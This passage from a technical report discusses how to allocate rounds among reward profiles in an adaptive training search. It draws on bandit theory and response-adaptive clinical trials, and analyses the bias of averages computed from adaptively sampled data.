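However, the solver and auditor don't play a zero-sum game, because under the default profile their rewards sum to 0 after a caught error and to 1 after a correct program with a harmless test. The theorem also concerns the average of the strategies, which a developer could deploy only by drawing a saved checkpoint at random for each problem. The 64 pairings from the Thompson run give a rough estimate of how that would have performed. Drawing one of the eight saved solvers and one of the eight saved auditors at random would score 0.165 on average, less than the final pair's 0.213, which is more consistent with a run that was still improving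 than with one that was cycling.

Switching could therefore help in this experiment, mainly through normalization and the interaction between the two models, but theory doesn't guarantee that it will. The other part of the controller's claim concerns the use of past results. The random controls in *DORB* and *LASeR* provide evidence on this part, and there random switching came close to the bandit.

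## Deciding how to allocate runs: lessons from response-adaptive clinical trials

After choosing a target, a researcher still has to decide how many rounds each profile gets. Equal allocation gives every profile the same number. A regret-minimizing bandit such as Thompson sampling gives more rounds to profiles that have done well so far. A best-option method assigns rounds where they most help identify the best profile at the end, so it often measures the runner-up about as much as the leader.

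Medical statisticians have argued over this choice for decades. In a clinical trial, the arms are treatments and each pull assigns a treatment to a patient, so an algorithm that favours the leading treatment may save lives during the trial. Statisticians call this practice response-adaptive randomization.

### Low regret and a good final choice

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast trials of treatments for a severe disease with a company's tests of skin cream formulas. The patients in the trials are ill, so giving one of them a poor treatment is a loss. The company cares only about the formula it eventually sells, and a poor formula costs no more to test than a good one.

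Each case has its own measure of regret. Let $\mu_a$ be the true value of option $a$ and $\mu^*$ the value of the best one. If the algorithm pulls option $a_t$ in round $t$ and recommends option $J_n$ after $n$ rounds, then

$$R_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}\big),\qquad r_n=\mu^*-\mu_{J_n}.$$

The cumulative regret $R_n$ is the sum of the losses during the search and matters for the severe disease. The simple regret $r_n$ is the loss from the final recommendation and matters for the cream.

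Bubeck and colleagues proved that the lower the cumulative regret an algorithm guarantees, the higher its simple regret must be in the worst case. This is because good options sometimes start badly. An option that succeeds half the time has about a 3% chance of failing on all of its first five pulls. A regret-minimizing algorithm then rarely pulls it, so the mistake can last. Over $n$ pulls, the best algorithms of this kind pull inferior options only about $\log n$ times, and the chance that a good option still looks bad after so few pulls shrinks slowly, like a negative power of $n$. Equal allocation keeps pulling every option, so the chance of a wrong recommendation falls exponentially in $n$.

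That advantage may take a long time to appear. For $K$ options with outcomes between 0 and 1, Bubeck and colleagues show that after $n$ rounds, equal allocation recommends a given option that is worse than the best by $\Delta$ with probability at most $e^{-\Delta^2\lfloor n/K\rfloor}$. With eight profiles, 80 rounds and a gap of 0.1, this bound is about 90%, too high to be useful. They found that with moderate budgets a regret-minimizing algorithm can do better, especially when there are many options, because equal allocation wastes rounds on poor ones. For small budgets, they say theory offers little guidance.

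In their simulations, recommending the option with the highest average as the winner worked better than recommending the one with the most pulls. But those options had fixed values, unlike reward profiles tested on a model that keeps changing.

### Methods built to find the best option

Thompson sampling can be slow to identify the best option. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (Russo, 2016) explains that once the algorithm gives one option a 95% chance of being the best, it tries the others only about once in 20 rounds. It then takes a long time to gather enough evidence about them to raise that chance to 99%.

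Russo's remedy, top-two Thompson sampling, adds one step. The algorithm draws a random score for each option as usual, then flips a coin. On heads it pulls the option with the highest score, and on tails it redraws the scores until a different option scores highest, then pulls that one. With a fair coin, about half of all pulls eventually go to the best option, and most of the others go to the options that perform closest to it.

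Russo tested this on five options with success rates from 10% to 50%. Top-two sampling reached a given level of confidence with fewer than half the measurements that equal allocation needed. Plain Thompson sampling matched top-two sampling at low levels of confidence, but needed over 60% more measurements to reach 95% confidence and over 250% more to reach 99%.

The economists Maximilian Kasy and Anja Sautmann proposed a similar rule, exploration sampling, for experiments that end in the choice of a policy. If $p_a$ is the current probability that option $a$ is the best, Thompson sampling picks it with probability $p_a$. Exploration sampling instead uses

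$$q_a=\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{\sum_b p_b(1-p_b)}.$$

Suppose three options have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 of being the best. Exploration sampling gives them 49%, 31% and 21% of the next pulls. If $p_1$ is the leader's probability, the leader can never get more than half of the pulls, because every rival $b$ has $1-p_b\ge p_1$. The rivals' terms in the denominator therefore add up to at least the leader's own term, $p_1(1-p_1)$.

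Kasy and Sautmann also claimed that exploration sampling reduces expected simple regret at the best possible rate among rules that give the best option half the pulls. Ariu, Kato and colleagues (2021) disproved this with a counterexample in *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification*. They showed that the rule is optimal for a different measure, which weights each option's shortfall by the probability, given the data, that the option is best. Exploration sampling is still a sensible rule, but no theorem shows that it is the fastest way to reach a good choice.

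*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a simpler method, Successive Rejects, which needs no probabilities. With $K$ options, it runs in $K-1$ phases. In each phase it pulls the surviving options equally often, then drops the one with the lowest average. Its performance is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

A researcher may also want to know how much better one profile is than another. Here, too, low regret has a price. Suppose two profiles differ by $\Delta$, each measurement has noise with standard deviation $s$, and the worse profile gets $m$ pulls. The cumulative regret is $m\Delta$, and the standard error of the estimated difference is at least $s/\sqrt m$. Therefore

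$$\text{standard error}\times\sqrt{\text{regret}}\;\ge\;s\sqrt{\Delta},$$

and halving the error can require four times the regret. David Simchi-Levi and Chonghuan Wang study this trade-off in *Multi-Armed Bandit Experimental Design*. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves a related limit, in which a researcher who wants pull counts that come out similarly in a repeat of the experiment must accept more regret. The counts from a low-regret search are therefore weak evidence by themselves.

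Thompson sampling, top-two sampling and exploration sampling would have behaved almost identically in the Princeton search. Each of the eight profiles stayed close to a one-in-eight chance of being the best under the Princeton controller, and in that situation all three rules pick each profile about an eighth of the time. A smaller noise setting $\sigma$ would have made the choice of rule matter, but it would also have increased the risk of settling on a profile because of an early lucky result.

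### From Thompson's proposal to the ECMO trial

*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to Thompson's 1933 paper, which proposed assigning more patients to whichever treatment looked better so far. Herbert Robbins in 1952 and Marvin Zelen in 1969 suggested a simpler rule called play-the-winner, in which the next patient gets the same treatment after a success and the other one after a failure. This rule isn't random, so a doctor who knows the last result also knows which treatment the next patient will get.

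L. J. Wei and Stephen Durham added randomness in 1978. *Conditional Information and Inference in Response-Adaptive Allocation Designs* (Lane, 2019) describes their method as an urn that starts with equal numbers of two kinds of ball, one for each treatment. A random draw decides each patient's treatment. After a success, the experimenters add balls for that treatment, and after a failure, they add balls for the other.

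The best-known use of the urn was a trial that Robert Bartlett and colleagues published in 1985. It compared conventional care with ECMO, which adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, in newborns with severe breathing failure. Of the 12 babies, 11 received ECMO and survived, and the one who received conventional care died.

The result was hard to interpret because the comparison group had only one baby, who might have been sicker than the others. If the treatment made no difference and exactly one of the 12 babies was going to die, an ordinary calculation gives a one-in-12 chance that it would be the baby on conventional care, or about 8%. This is above the 5% threshold that researchers commonly use. The calculation treats the group sizes as fixed in advance, but the urn had set them partly in response to the death. Statisticians disagreed about whether to compare such a result with every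 trial the urn could have produced, or only with those that had the same group sizes. Lane found that either approach can be the more precise, depending on the case.

The urn design made this imbalance fairly likely. Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each kind and gains one after each result, and that ECMO always works and conventional care always fails. Every result then adds an ECMO ball, so patient $i$ gets conventional care with probability $1/(i+1)$. In a trial of 12 patients, there is a $1/13$ (8%) chance that nobody gets conventional care and a 24% chance that exactly one patient does. Nearly a third of such trials would end with at most one comparison patient. This outcome becomes more likely the better the new treatment works.

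Researchers then ran a second ECMO trial with fixed randomization. Robertson and colleagues largely blame the controversy for how rarely trials used adaptive randomization over the next 20 years. One exception, a 1994 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, used the same urn but began with a period designed to prevent a shortage of comparison patients. Later cancer trials such as BATTLE and I-SPY 2 revived Thompson's idea on a larger scale, with several treatments and with patients grouped by biological markers. I-SPY 2 could also drop treatments, add new ones, or "graduate" promising ones out of the trial. REMAP-CAP, a pneumonia trial later extended to COVID-19, also used adaptive randomization.

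### Power with two treatments

Critics' most common complaint is that adaptive randomization costs statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose two treatments have equally noisy outcomes and a share $\rho$ of the patients gets one of them. Compared with an equal split, the variance of the estimated difference is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{4\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

Compared with an equal split, a 60/40 split raises the variance by only 4%, but a 90/10 split multiplies it by 2.8. Adaptation therefore reduces precision only slightly when it is mild, but can make a comparison useless when it is strong.

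*Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from a simulated trial with 116 patients. A bandit method called the Gittins index put 87.9% of the patients on the better treatment, but power was 23.7%, compared with 90.0% under equal randomization. A fixed 88/12 split would have reduced power only to about 55–60%. The rest of the loss probably came from variation in the split from trial to trial and from the adjusted threshold for the adaptive design's test.

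Equal allocation isn't always the most powerful choice, however, because a treatment with noisier outcomes needs more patients. The allocation that minimizes the variance of the estimated difference, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives each treatment a share proportional to its standard deviation. With success rates of 70% and 90%, the standard deviations are 0.46 and 0.30, so about 60% of the patients would get the worse treatment, which is an ethical problem in a trial.

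William Rosenberger and colleagues looked for the allocation that minimizes the expected number of failures while keeping power fixed. In every case they simulated, a design that aims for this allocation was at least as powerful as complete randomization and produced fewer failures.

Song and colleagues also describe a simulated trial with 600 patients in which an adaptive method had 85.0% power, compared with 74.2% for complete randomization. The adaptive method also put 58.4% of the patients on the better treatment. Much of the gain in power may come from the analysis rather than the allocation, because the adaptive trial's analysis took the patients' characteristics into account, while the comparison trial used a simple t-test.

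### Power with several treatments

With more than two treatments, power can mean detecting that any treatment works, detecting that a particular one works, or selecting the best. A design can do well on one of these and badly on another. Kyle Wathen and Peter Thall simulated trials with five treatments and found that common adaptive methods were much less likely than equal randomization to select superior treatments. Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin found that a trial with four treatments needed more patients on average under adaptive randomization.

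Robertson and colleagues point out that these studies all tested Thompson sampling or close variants of it. In trials with three treatments, methods that aim for a calculated allocation raised the power to detect any difference by 2 to 4 percentage points. When only one treatment works, even variants of Thompson sampling can beat a design that drops treatments in stages. Power also depends strongly on how many patients the control group gets.

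A search over eight profiles is more like these trials than like a two-treatment trial. Adaptation can help find one good profile among several poor ones, but it has little difference to exploit when all the profiles are nearly equal, as they were in the final Princeton estimates.

### Imbalance toward the worse treatment

Adaptive randomization is meant to send more patients to the better treatment, but it can also send more to the worse one. Thall and colleagues simulated trials with up to 200 patients and found that Thompson sampling assigned at least 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one in as many as 43% of trials, depending on the success rates. Robertson and colleagues compared many methods, simulating 10,000 trials of each. The table shows some of their results for trials with 200 patients and success rates of 25% and 35%.

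| Allocation rule | Average surplus on the better treatment | Chance of more than 20 extra patients on the worse one | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 0 | 6.9% | 60 |
| Thompson sampling | 95 | 13.7% | 65 |
| Thompson sampling, damped early on | 50 | 3.8% | 63 |
| Randomized play-the-winner | 14 | 1.1% | 61 |
| Efficient design for few failures at fixed power | 16 | 0.0% | 61 |

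Equal randomization sometimes produces lopsided groups because each patient's treatment depends on a separate coin toss. Thompson sampling doubles that risk, and its imbalances are far more severe. In the worst 2.5% of its trials, at least 191 of the 200 patients received the worse treatment. On average, though, it produces five more successes than equal randomization. With 654 patients, enough for equal randomization to have 80% power, the risk of lopsided groups under Thompson sampling falls to 4.2%.

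The damped version raises Thompson's probabilities to a power that grows from 0 to one half over the trial, then rescales them to sum to 1, so allocation is almost equal at first. It keeps more than half the gain in successes and has a lower risk of imbalance than equal randomization.

### False positives

A type I error, or false positive, is a finding of a difference that doesn't exist. Researchers usually try to keep its probability at 5%. In one simulation of 100 patients that Robertson and colleagues cite, a variant of Thompson sampling had a false positive rate of about 9% with standard analysis. The rate rose to almost 15% when success rates drifted upward during the trial.

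Rules that aim for maximum power can do even worse in small trials. *A Computational Method for Type I Error Rate Control* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule aiming for Neyman's allocation whose false positive rate reached 82.2% with 50 patients. This is probably because a treatment's outcomes appear not to vary when its first few patients all have the same outcome. The rule then gives that treatment almost no more patients, and the test treats its success rate as if it were known exactly.

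Better tests can fix this. Baas and colleagues compute the exact probability of each possible result under the allocation rule, then set the threshold so that the false positive rate stays at or below its limit. Their method still had substantially more power than equal allocation when combined with a design that protects the better treatment's share of patients. But it is for yes-or-no outcomes and two treatments, so it can't be applied directly to a search over eight profiles.

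### Weighing the critics and the defenders

Michael Proschan and Scott Evans argue that adaptive randomization "causes numerous problems that more than offset any potential benefits" and discourage its use in trials. Korn and Freidlin stress the extra patients it needs and the bias that can arise when the mix of patients changes over time. Robertson and colleagues don't recommend adaptive randomization in general, but they argue that its critics often reject a large family of methods because of problems that only a few of them have, and the table above supports this argument.

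For searches over rewards, though, the critics' evidence is more relevant, because the Princeton controller uses Thompson sampling, the method they studied most. The controller pulled each profile nearly equally often, which protected comparisons between profiles but left little evidence about what a controller that clearly favored some profiles would have achieved.

### What researchers have checked, and what regulators require

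Song and colleagues searched six databases in October 2025 for studies of statistical inference under adaptive allocation in health research. Of 774 records, 36 studies qualified. For each of four performance measures, they counted how many studies needed it and how many of those reported a numerical check of it. Coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which an interval contains the true value.

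| Measure | Studies where it was relevant | Studies that evaluated it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 32 | 26 |
| Type I error | 32 | 23 |
| Bias of the estimates | 35 | 8 |
| Coverage of the intervals | 12 | 5 |

Researchers have therefore studied far more thoroughly whether a trial can detect a difference than whether it estimates that difference correctly. This matters for reward searches, where people want to use the log to estimate each profile's value. The evidence is mostly theoretical or simulated, and only ten of the 36 studies applied their methods to real data or a real trial. One reviewer did most of the screening, and the search terms favoured studies of hypothesis tests, which may have exaggerated the gap somewhat.

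Drug regulators focus on errors too. Baas and colleagues call control of the type I error (false positive) rate a minimal requirement for any clinical trial. In its 2019 guidance on adaptive designs, the US Food and Drug Administration expects sponsors to plan every adaptation before the trial begins, so that nobody can choose a rule to suit the results. When theory can't supply the error rates, sponsors can estimate them by simulation. They generate many artificial trials in which the treatments are equally good, apply the planned analysis to each, and count the false positives. If there are too many, they make the significance threshold stricter. Robertson and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee the error rate in situations that weren't simulated.

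In June 2025, the International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates drug regulation between countries, released E20, a draft guideline on adaptive trials, for public comment. Drug regulators' rules don't apply to training language models, but planning the analysis and simulating its errors beforehand would be useful there too.

### Precautions that carry over to reward search

The ECMO trial shows why a search needs a protected control arm, a profile guaranteed a share of the rounds whatever the results. The default profile is the obvious choice. If the aim is to compare each of seven other profiles with the default and all measurements are equally noisy, the default should get $\sqrt7\approx2.6$ times as many rounds as each of the others. In an 80-round search, this means about 22 rounds for the default and about eight for each alternative. The standard error of each comparison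 is then 9% smaller than if every profile got ten rounds. The Princeton controller gave the default nine rounds. Spreading the control rounds over the whole run also helps reveal whether results drift as the models train.

A search should also pull every profile the same number of times, and more than once, before it starts adapting. Suppose the true gap between two profiles equals the standard deviation of a single measurement. The worse profile then looks better 24% of the time after one pull each, 11% after three, and about 1% after ten. With eight profiles, three pulls each take 24 rounds, a large part of an 80-round budget, but a controller that adapts after one pull each is often following noise.

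After that, a minimum selection probability stops the controller from abandoning any profile. With a minimum of 5% for each of eight profiles, the leader has at most a 65% chance of selection in each round, and each profile gets at least four pulls on average over 80 rounds. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) describes a field experiment with a similar safeguard, in which Stefano Caria and colleagues assigned 3,709 job seekers to cash, information, a behavioural nudge or a control group using a tempered version of Thompson sampling that always kept some chance of each. *A Comparison of Methods for Adaptive Experimentation* (2022) describes the tempering setting as a way to choose between low regret and accurate estimates. A minimum probability also makes later corrections more stable, since many of them divide by the selection probability.

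Simulating the search beforehand is much easier than simulating a drug trial. The researcher invents a true value for each profile, a noise level and some drift, then runs the controller thousands of times on artificial measurements, which takes minutes and trains no models. In one scenario, all the profiles should be equally good. With eight such profiles and ten measurements of each, an ordinary 5% test of the highest average against the lowest finds a "significant" difference about half the time. The simulations should also measure bias and coverage, which most of the studies in Song and colleagues' review left out.

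Published simulations from medicine are a poor substitute, because they usually assume that each patient's result is independent of earlier patients' treatments. A simulation of a search like Princeton's must also model how earlier profiles affect later measurements. Training a fresh copy of the model for each measurement, as Ahmadi and colleagues did, would make the search much more like a clinical trial, but it would take far more compute.

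### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

The main ethical reason for adaptation doesn't apply to testing rewards, because nobody is harmed when a model spends a few rounds on a poor profile in a sandbox. Any benefit to people comes later, when someone deploys the result. Testing rewards is therefore more like testing the skin cream than treating the severe disease, and simple regret matters more than cumulative regret if the aim is to find a good profile.

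This also gives designers more freedom. A doctor can't easily justify giving 60% of patients the worse treatment to make a comparison more precise, but a researcher can give extra rounds to a poor profile whenever its results are noisier. The warning about small samples still applies, since three measurements give only a very rough estimate of a profile's noise.

Adaptation saves computing time only if it reaches the answer in fewer rounds, because a round takes about as long under a good profile as under a bad one, roughly three quarters of a processor-hour in the Princeton experiment. If a best-option method could halve an 80-round search, as it did in Russo's example with well-separated options, it would save about 30 processor-hours. The savings could be much larger with fresh copies of the model, because training one pair of models for the full length takes about 60 processor-hours,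 and dropping a clearly poor profile early avoids several of these runs. However, equal allocation with fresh copies can run on many machines at once, while an adaptive search has to wait for results before choosing what to run next.

The skin-cream comparison fails if the researcher wants to keep the model trained during the search, because bad rounds can damage that model. Cumulative regret is still the wrong measure, since it counts round 5 as heavily as round 80 and the researcher keeps only the model from the end of the run. A profile that scores badly for a few rounds may still improve the model later, but a controller that minimizes regret would learn to avoid it.

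## Reading each profile's average: the bias that adaptive sampling causes

A profile's plain average tends to be too low when the controller avoids profiles after a few bad results. Some of those results were probably bad luck, but the controller then collects little new data to correct them. A profile with a lucky start gets more pulls, and the new results bring its average back down towards its true value.

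This is a bias, an error that remains after averaging over many repeats of the whole search, so a profile's average can still be too high in any single search. To see how the bias arises, we can first assume that each profile has a fixed true value and that every pull returns this value plus independent noise.

### A search with three pulls

Suppose two options each succeed half the time. The controller pulls each once, then gives the third pull to whichever did better, with ties going to option 1. The first two pulls have four equally likely outcomes.

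| First results (option 1, option 2) | Third pull | Option 1's expected average | Option 2's expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, failure | Option 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Failure, success | Option 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Success, failure | Option 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Success, success | Option 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Mean of the four cases | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

Both options have a true value of 0.5, so both averages have a bias of -0.0625. A second pull of option 1 raises its expected average from 0 to 0.25 after a failure and lowers it from 1 to 0.75 after a success. These changes don't cancel, because option 1 always gets a second pull after a success but only half the time after a failure.

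This example comes from Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, who give the bias for any success rates $m_1$ and $m_2$:

$$\text{bias}_1=-\tfrac12\,m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2,\qquad \text{bias}_2=-\tfrac12\,m_2(1-m_2)(1-m_1).$$

With both rates at 0.5, each formula gives -0.0625. The factor $m_1(1-m_1)$ is the variance of a single result from option 1. The factor $m_2$ is how much the controller raises option 1's chance of getting the third pull when that result is a success rather than a failure, from $1-m_2$ to 1. A success from option 2 raises that option's chance from 0 to $1-m_1$.

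The bias can therefore differ between equally good options. If both succeed 90% of the time, the bias is -0.0405 for option 1 and -0.0045 for option 2, so option 1 looks worse on average just because it wins the ties.

### Why the bias is negative in general

Nie and colleagues prove that the same thing happens under any controller that meets two conditions. The first, which they call Exploit, is that a controller that would pick a profile at its current average must also pick it at a higher average if everything else stays the same, including the number of pulls and the controller's random draws. The second, independence of irrelevant options, is that when the controller doesn't pick a profile, that profile's past results must not affect which of the others it picks.

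Under these conditions, after any number of rounds fixed in advance, each profile's expected average is at or below its true value. It equals the true value only if the profile's own results have no effect on how many pulls it gets. With two profiles, Exploit alone is enough to rule out upward bias. Ordinary Gaussian Thompson sampling meets both conditions, as does the greedy rule of always pulling the current leader.

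To prove this, Nie and colleagues hold the other profiles' results and the controller's random draws fixed, so that a profile's pull count depends only on its own results. Consider the last result that can still change the count. Suppose the profile has an average of $m$ after this result, which is its $l$-th, and will end with $n$ pulls. The remaining $n-l$ results each have an expected value of $\mu$, the profile's true value, so its expected final average is

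$$\mu+\frac{l}{n}\,(m-\mu).$$

More pulls shrink the error in a profile's average, whether the average is too high or too low. Under Exploit, a better $l$-th result leads to at least as many pulls as a worse one. If it leads to more, then either the worse result leaves an average below $\mu$ that extra pulls would have raised, or the better result leaves an average above $\mu$ that fewer pulls would have kept high. In both cases, making the counts more equal would raise the expected final average. The expected average is therefore highest when the pull count doesn't depend on the profile's results, and it then equals exactly $\mu$.

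In simulations, the bias was often large in short searches. Nie and colleagues tested Thompson sampling on five options with true values from 0.25 to 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 80 pulls, the bias was -0.11, a little under half the standard error of 0.25 that each average would have had if the controller had split the pulls evenly. After 100 pulls, at least three of the five averages were too low in 67% of the searches, and all five were too low in 7%. Under the greedy rule, the bias was still -0.21 after 1,000 pulls, because that rule can permanently drop an option after a few bad results.

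### A formula for the size of the bias

The bias also has an exact expression that doesn't need either condition. Let $N$ be the number of times the controller pulls a profile, $S$ the sum of the results, and $\hat\mu=S/N$ their average. Whatever has happened before, each new pull of the profile has an expected result of $\mu$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\mu\,\mathbb{E}[N].$$

Since $S=\hat\mu N$, the covariance between the average and the pull count is

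$$\text{Cov}(\hat\mu,N)=\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu N]-\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu]\,\mathbb{E}[N]=\big(\mu-\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu]\big)\,\mathbb{E}[N],$$

and rearranging gives

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu]-\mu=-\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat\mu,N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

The covariance is positive when a profile gets more pulls in the searches where its average is high, and the average is then too low in expectation. In the three-pull example, option 1 gets 1.75 pulls on average and the covariance is 0.109, so the bias is again -0.0625.

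The same algebra shows that pooling removes the bias. If many researchers ran the same search and pooled all their pulls of one profile, the pooled average would approach $\mu$. The bias appears when each search's average counts equally, because searches that stopped sampling the profile early, after results that were low by chance, then count as much as those that sampled it many times.

A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the formula also limits how large the bias can be:

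$$\frac{|\text{bias}|}{\text{sd}(\hat\mu)}\le\frac{\text{sd}(N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

If a profile's pull count would vary by about 10% between repeats of the search, the bias is at most a tenth of the average's standard deviation. The bias can be much larger if the count could easily have been 3 or 30.

The covariance depends on how much a lucky or unlucky result changes the later choices. Nie and colleagues found that the bias tends to be largest when the gap between a profile and its rival is moderate, because a bad result can then end the profile's testing. If the rival is far ahead, the profile gets few further pulls whatever its results. If the two are very close, one bad result does little to reduce the profile's chance of another pull.

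As a search gets longer, a profile's average is sure to approach the true value only if the profile's own pull count keeps growing. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, describe a controller that pulls an option once and never pulls it again if the result is extreme. Most searches keep pulling the option, so its expected pull count grows without limit as the search gets longer. In the other searches, its average stays at the one extreme result.

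### Stopping and choosing push averages up

A search can also adapt by stopping when the results look good, or by reporting whichever profile looks best. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that both practices push averages up, whereas sampling profiles more often when their results are good pushes their averages down.

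In their stopping example, a researcher alternates between two options and stops at option 1's first success. The results have no influence on which option comes next, so there is no sampling bias. Option 1 ends with exactly one success in $N$ pulls, so its average is $1/N$. If its true success rate is $\mu$, the bias is

$$\frac{\mu\ln(1/\mu)}{1-\mu}-\mu.$$

For a success rate of 0.5, the bias is +0.193, so the researcher would report a rate of 0.69 on average. The covariance formula still applies, but here the average is high when the pull count is low, so the covariance is negative and the bias is positive.

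More realistically, a researcher might alternate between a new profile and the default and stop once the new one is clearly ahead. Shin and colleagues show that the new profile's average is then too high and the default's is too low, which exaggerates the gap between them even though both profiles had the same number of pulls.

When a search adapts in several ways at once, the net bias can go in either direction. lil'UCB, a method for finding the best option, stops when one option's pulls exceed a set multiple of all the others' combined, then names that option. Shin and colleagues prove that the named option's average is biased upward. They call the title of the earlier paper by Nie and colleagues "unfortunately misleading for practitioners", because the paper's theorem covers only a profile and a stopping time fixed in advance. Nie and colleagues do explain in their discussion, though,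 that the average of the best-looking option tends to be too high.

Both biases appear in the three-pull example. The expected average for each option is 0.4375, but the expected value of the higher average is 0.6875. A reader should expect a profile's average to be too low if they picked the profile before looking at the log, and too high if they picked it for having the highest average.

The other 2019 paper by Shin and colleagues adds rewinding, in which an analyst goes back to an earlier point in the search after seeing all the data, for example to quote a profile's average at its peak. Someone who trains for 80 rounds and reports the principal's value from the best-scoring round makes a similar choice, and the reported value is likely to be too high.

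### How large the bias is under UCB1

For one widely used bandit algorithm, UCB1, Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, worked out the size of the sampling bias in long searches. UCB1 is also one of the controllers that Agarwal and colleagues describe in connection with a toy version of their solver-auditor game. In round $t$ it picks the option with the highest value of

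$$\hat\mu_a+\frac{f_t}{\sqrt{n_a}},\qquad f_t=\sqrt{2\ln t},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the option's average so far and $n_a$ is its number of pulls. The added term is a bonus for options with little data. A larger $f_t$ means more exploration, and Wang and colleagues also cover versions of the algorithm with faster-growing bonuses.

Suppose $k$ options are tied for best, with $k$ at least 2, and each measurement has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $T$ rounds, each tied option has about $n=T/k$ pulls, and for large $T$ its bias is approximately

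$$-\frac{2\sigma^2}{f_T\sqrt n}\Big(1-\frac1k\Big).$$

The standard error of an ordinary average is $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the bias is $(2\sigma/f_T)(1-1/k)$ times the standard error. This ratio shrinks very slowly, at the rate $1/\sqrt{\ln T}$.

With eight tied profiles, 80 pulls and noise of 1, $f_T=\sqrt{2\ln 80}\approx2.96$ and each profile has about ten pulls. The bias is then about -0.19, or 0.59 of a standard error. (Strictly, the theorem needs noise slightly below 1, which barely changes the result.)

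Wang and colleagues also give the expected Z-statistic, which divides each search's error by a standard error based on the actual pull count. The expected Z-statistic here is about -0.3, half the other figure. Dividing by this standard error gives less weight to searches with few pulls, where the average is most likely to be too low. Weighting each search by its pull count would remove the bias. The Z-statistic in effect weights by the square root of the count, which removes half of it. With a thousand times as many pulls, the expected Z-statistic would still be about -0.18.

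These numbers are only a rough guide to an 80-round search, because the formula describes what happens as $T$ grows. They also don't apply to Thompson sampling, which Wang and colleagues leave as an open problem. Their proof requires pull counts that settle close to predictable values, and earlier researchers classified Thompson sampling as unstable in this sense.

Exact ties are rare, but Wang and colleagues conjecture that near-ties behave the same way if the gaps are small compared with $f_T/\sqrt T$, which is about 0.33 after 80 rounds. The average for an option that is best by a clear margin has almost no bias, because the option gets nearly all the pulls whether or not it is lucky.

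For clearly worse options, the bias is proportional to $1/n$, like the square of the standard error. At large pull counts, this is far smaller than the bias of a tied option with the same number of pulls. The bias matters little in practice because an option that trails the best by $\Delta$ gets only about $f_T^2/\Delta^2$ pulls, so random error is the bigger problem. At that pull count, the option's gap from the best in the log is too large by a fraction of about $\sigma^2/\ln T$, which is about 4% in a 1,000-round search with noise of 0.5.

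The bias also affects tests. Suppose three options are tied for best after 1,000 rounds, the noise is 0.99, and a researcher uses an ordinary 5% test to check whether one option's true value is below a stated value. If the two values are equal, the researcher will wrongly find a shortfall about 6.8% of the time, and still about 6.6% of the time after 10,000 rounds. A two-sided test is much less affected because fewer errors on one side nearly offset the extra errors on the other.

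More exploration reduces the bias but raises the regret. The expected Z-statistic is proportional to $1/f_T$ and the regret to $f_T^2$, so halving the bias raises the regret about fourfold. That can be a reasonable tradeoff in a search over rewards, where regret matters less than in medicine.

### What this means for the Princeton log

In the Princeton run, this bias was probably small, because the controller pulled the eight profiles nearly equally often. If the profiles were about equally good, the spread of their counts within the run indicates how much a single profile's count would vary between repeats. The counts have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so the bias in a plain average would be at most about a tenth of that average's standard deviation. This limit is only a rough estimate because it comes from one run.

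Agarwal and colleagues reported discounted estimates rather than plain averages. The covariance formula still works for these if discounted pull counts replace ordinary ones, because the discount depends only on how long ago a pull happened. The discounted counts vary much more, from 0.26 to 2.05, which raises the limit on the bias to about half a standard deviation. The theorem of Nie and colleagues doesn't settle the direction of the bias either, because discounting violates its Exploit condition. A profile whose good results are all old can have a high plain average and still lose to one with better recent results.

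The bias in the discounted estimates is probably well below this limit, because the controller reacted weakly to its measurements. Suppose the eight profiles are equal, the typical score spread is 0.4, and luck raises one profile's estimate by 0.05, nearly three times the range of the final estimates. That profile's chance of selection would rise only from 12.5% to about 15%. Any remaining bias would also lower all eight estimates by similar amounts, so it would affect comparisons between them less than it affects each estimate.

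The run had a fixed length of 80 rounds, which should also rule out stopping bias. However, Agarwal and colleagues mention failed or cancelled jobs, relaunches and additional seeds during development, without saying what led to each. If early results influenced which run they continued or reported, the published values would be biased upward.

The models' improvement over the run is a much bigger problem, because a profile's average could depend far more on when it was pulled than on luck.

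### Signs of a large bias in other logs

Uneven pull counts are a reason to check the averages for bias. Suppose eight profiles ended with 45, 10, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2 pulls. If they were equally good, the same calculation would put the limit at 1.3 standard deviations, which rules out very little. But the counts could also be uneven because one profile is much better, and then the bias may be small. Repeating the search with new seeds would help distinguish these cases. If the same profile gets most of the pulls every time, luck has little influence on the counts. If the most-pulled profile changes between repeats, the averages of the rarely pulled profiles are probably too low.

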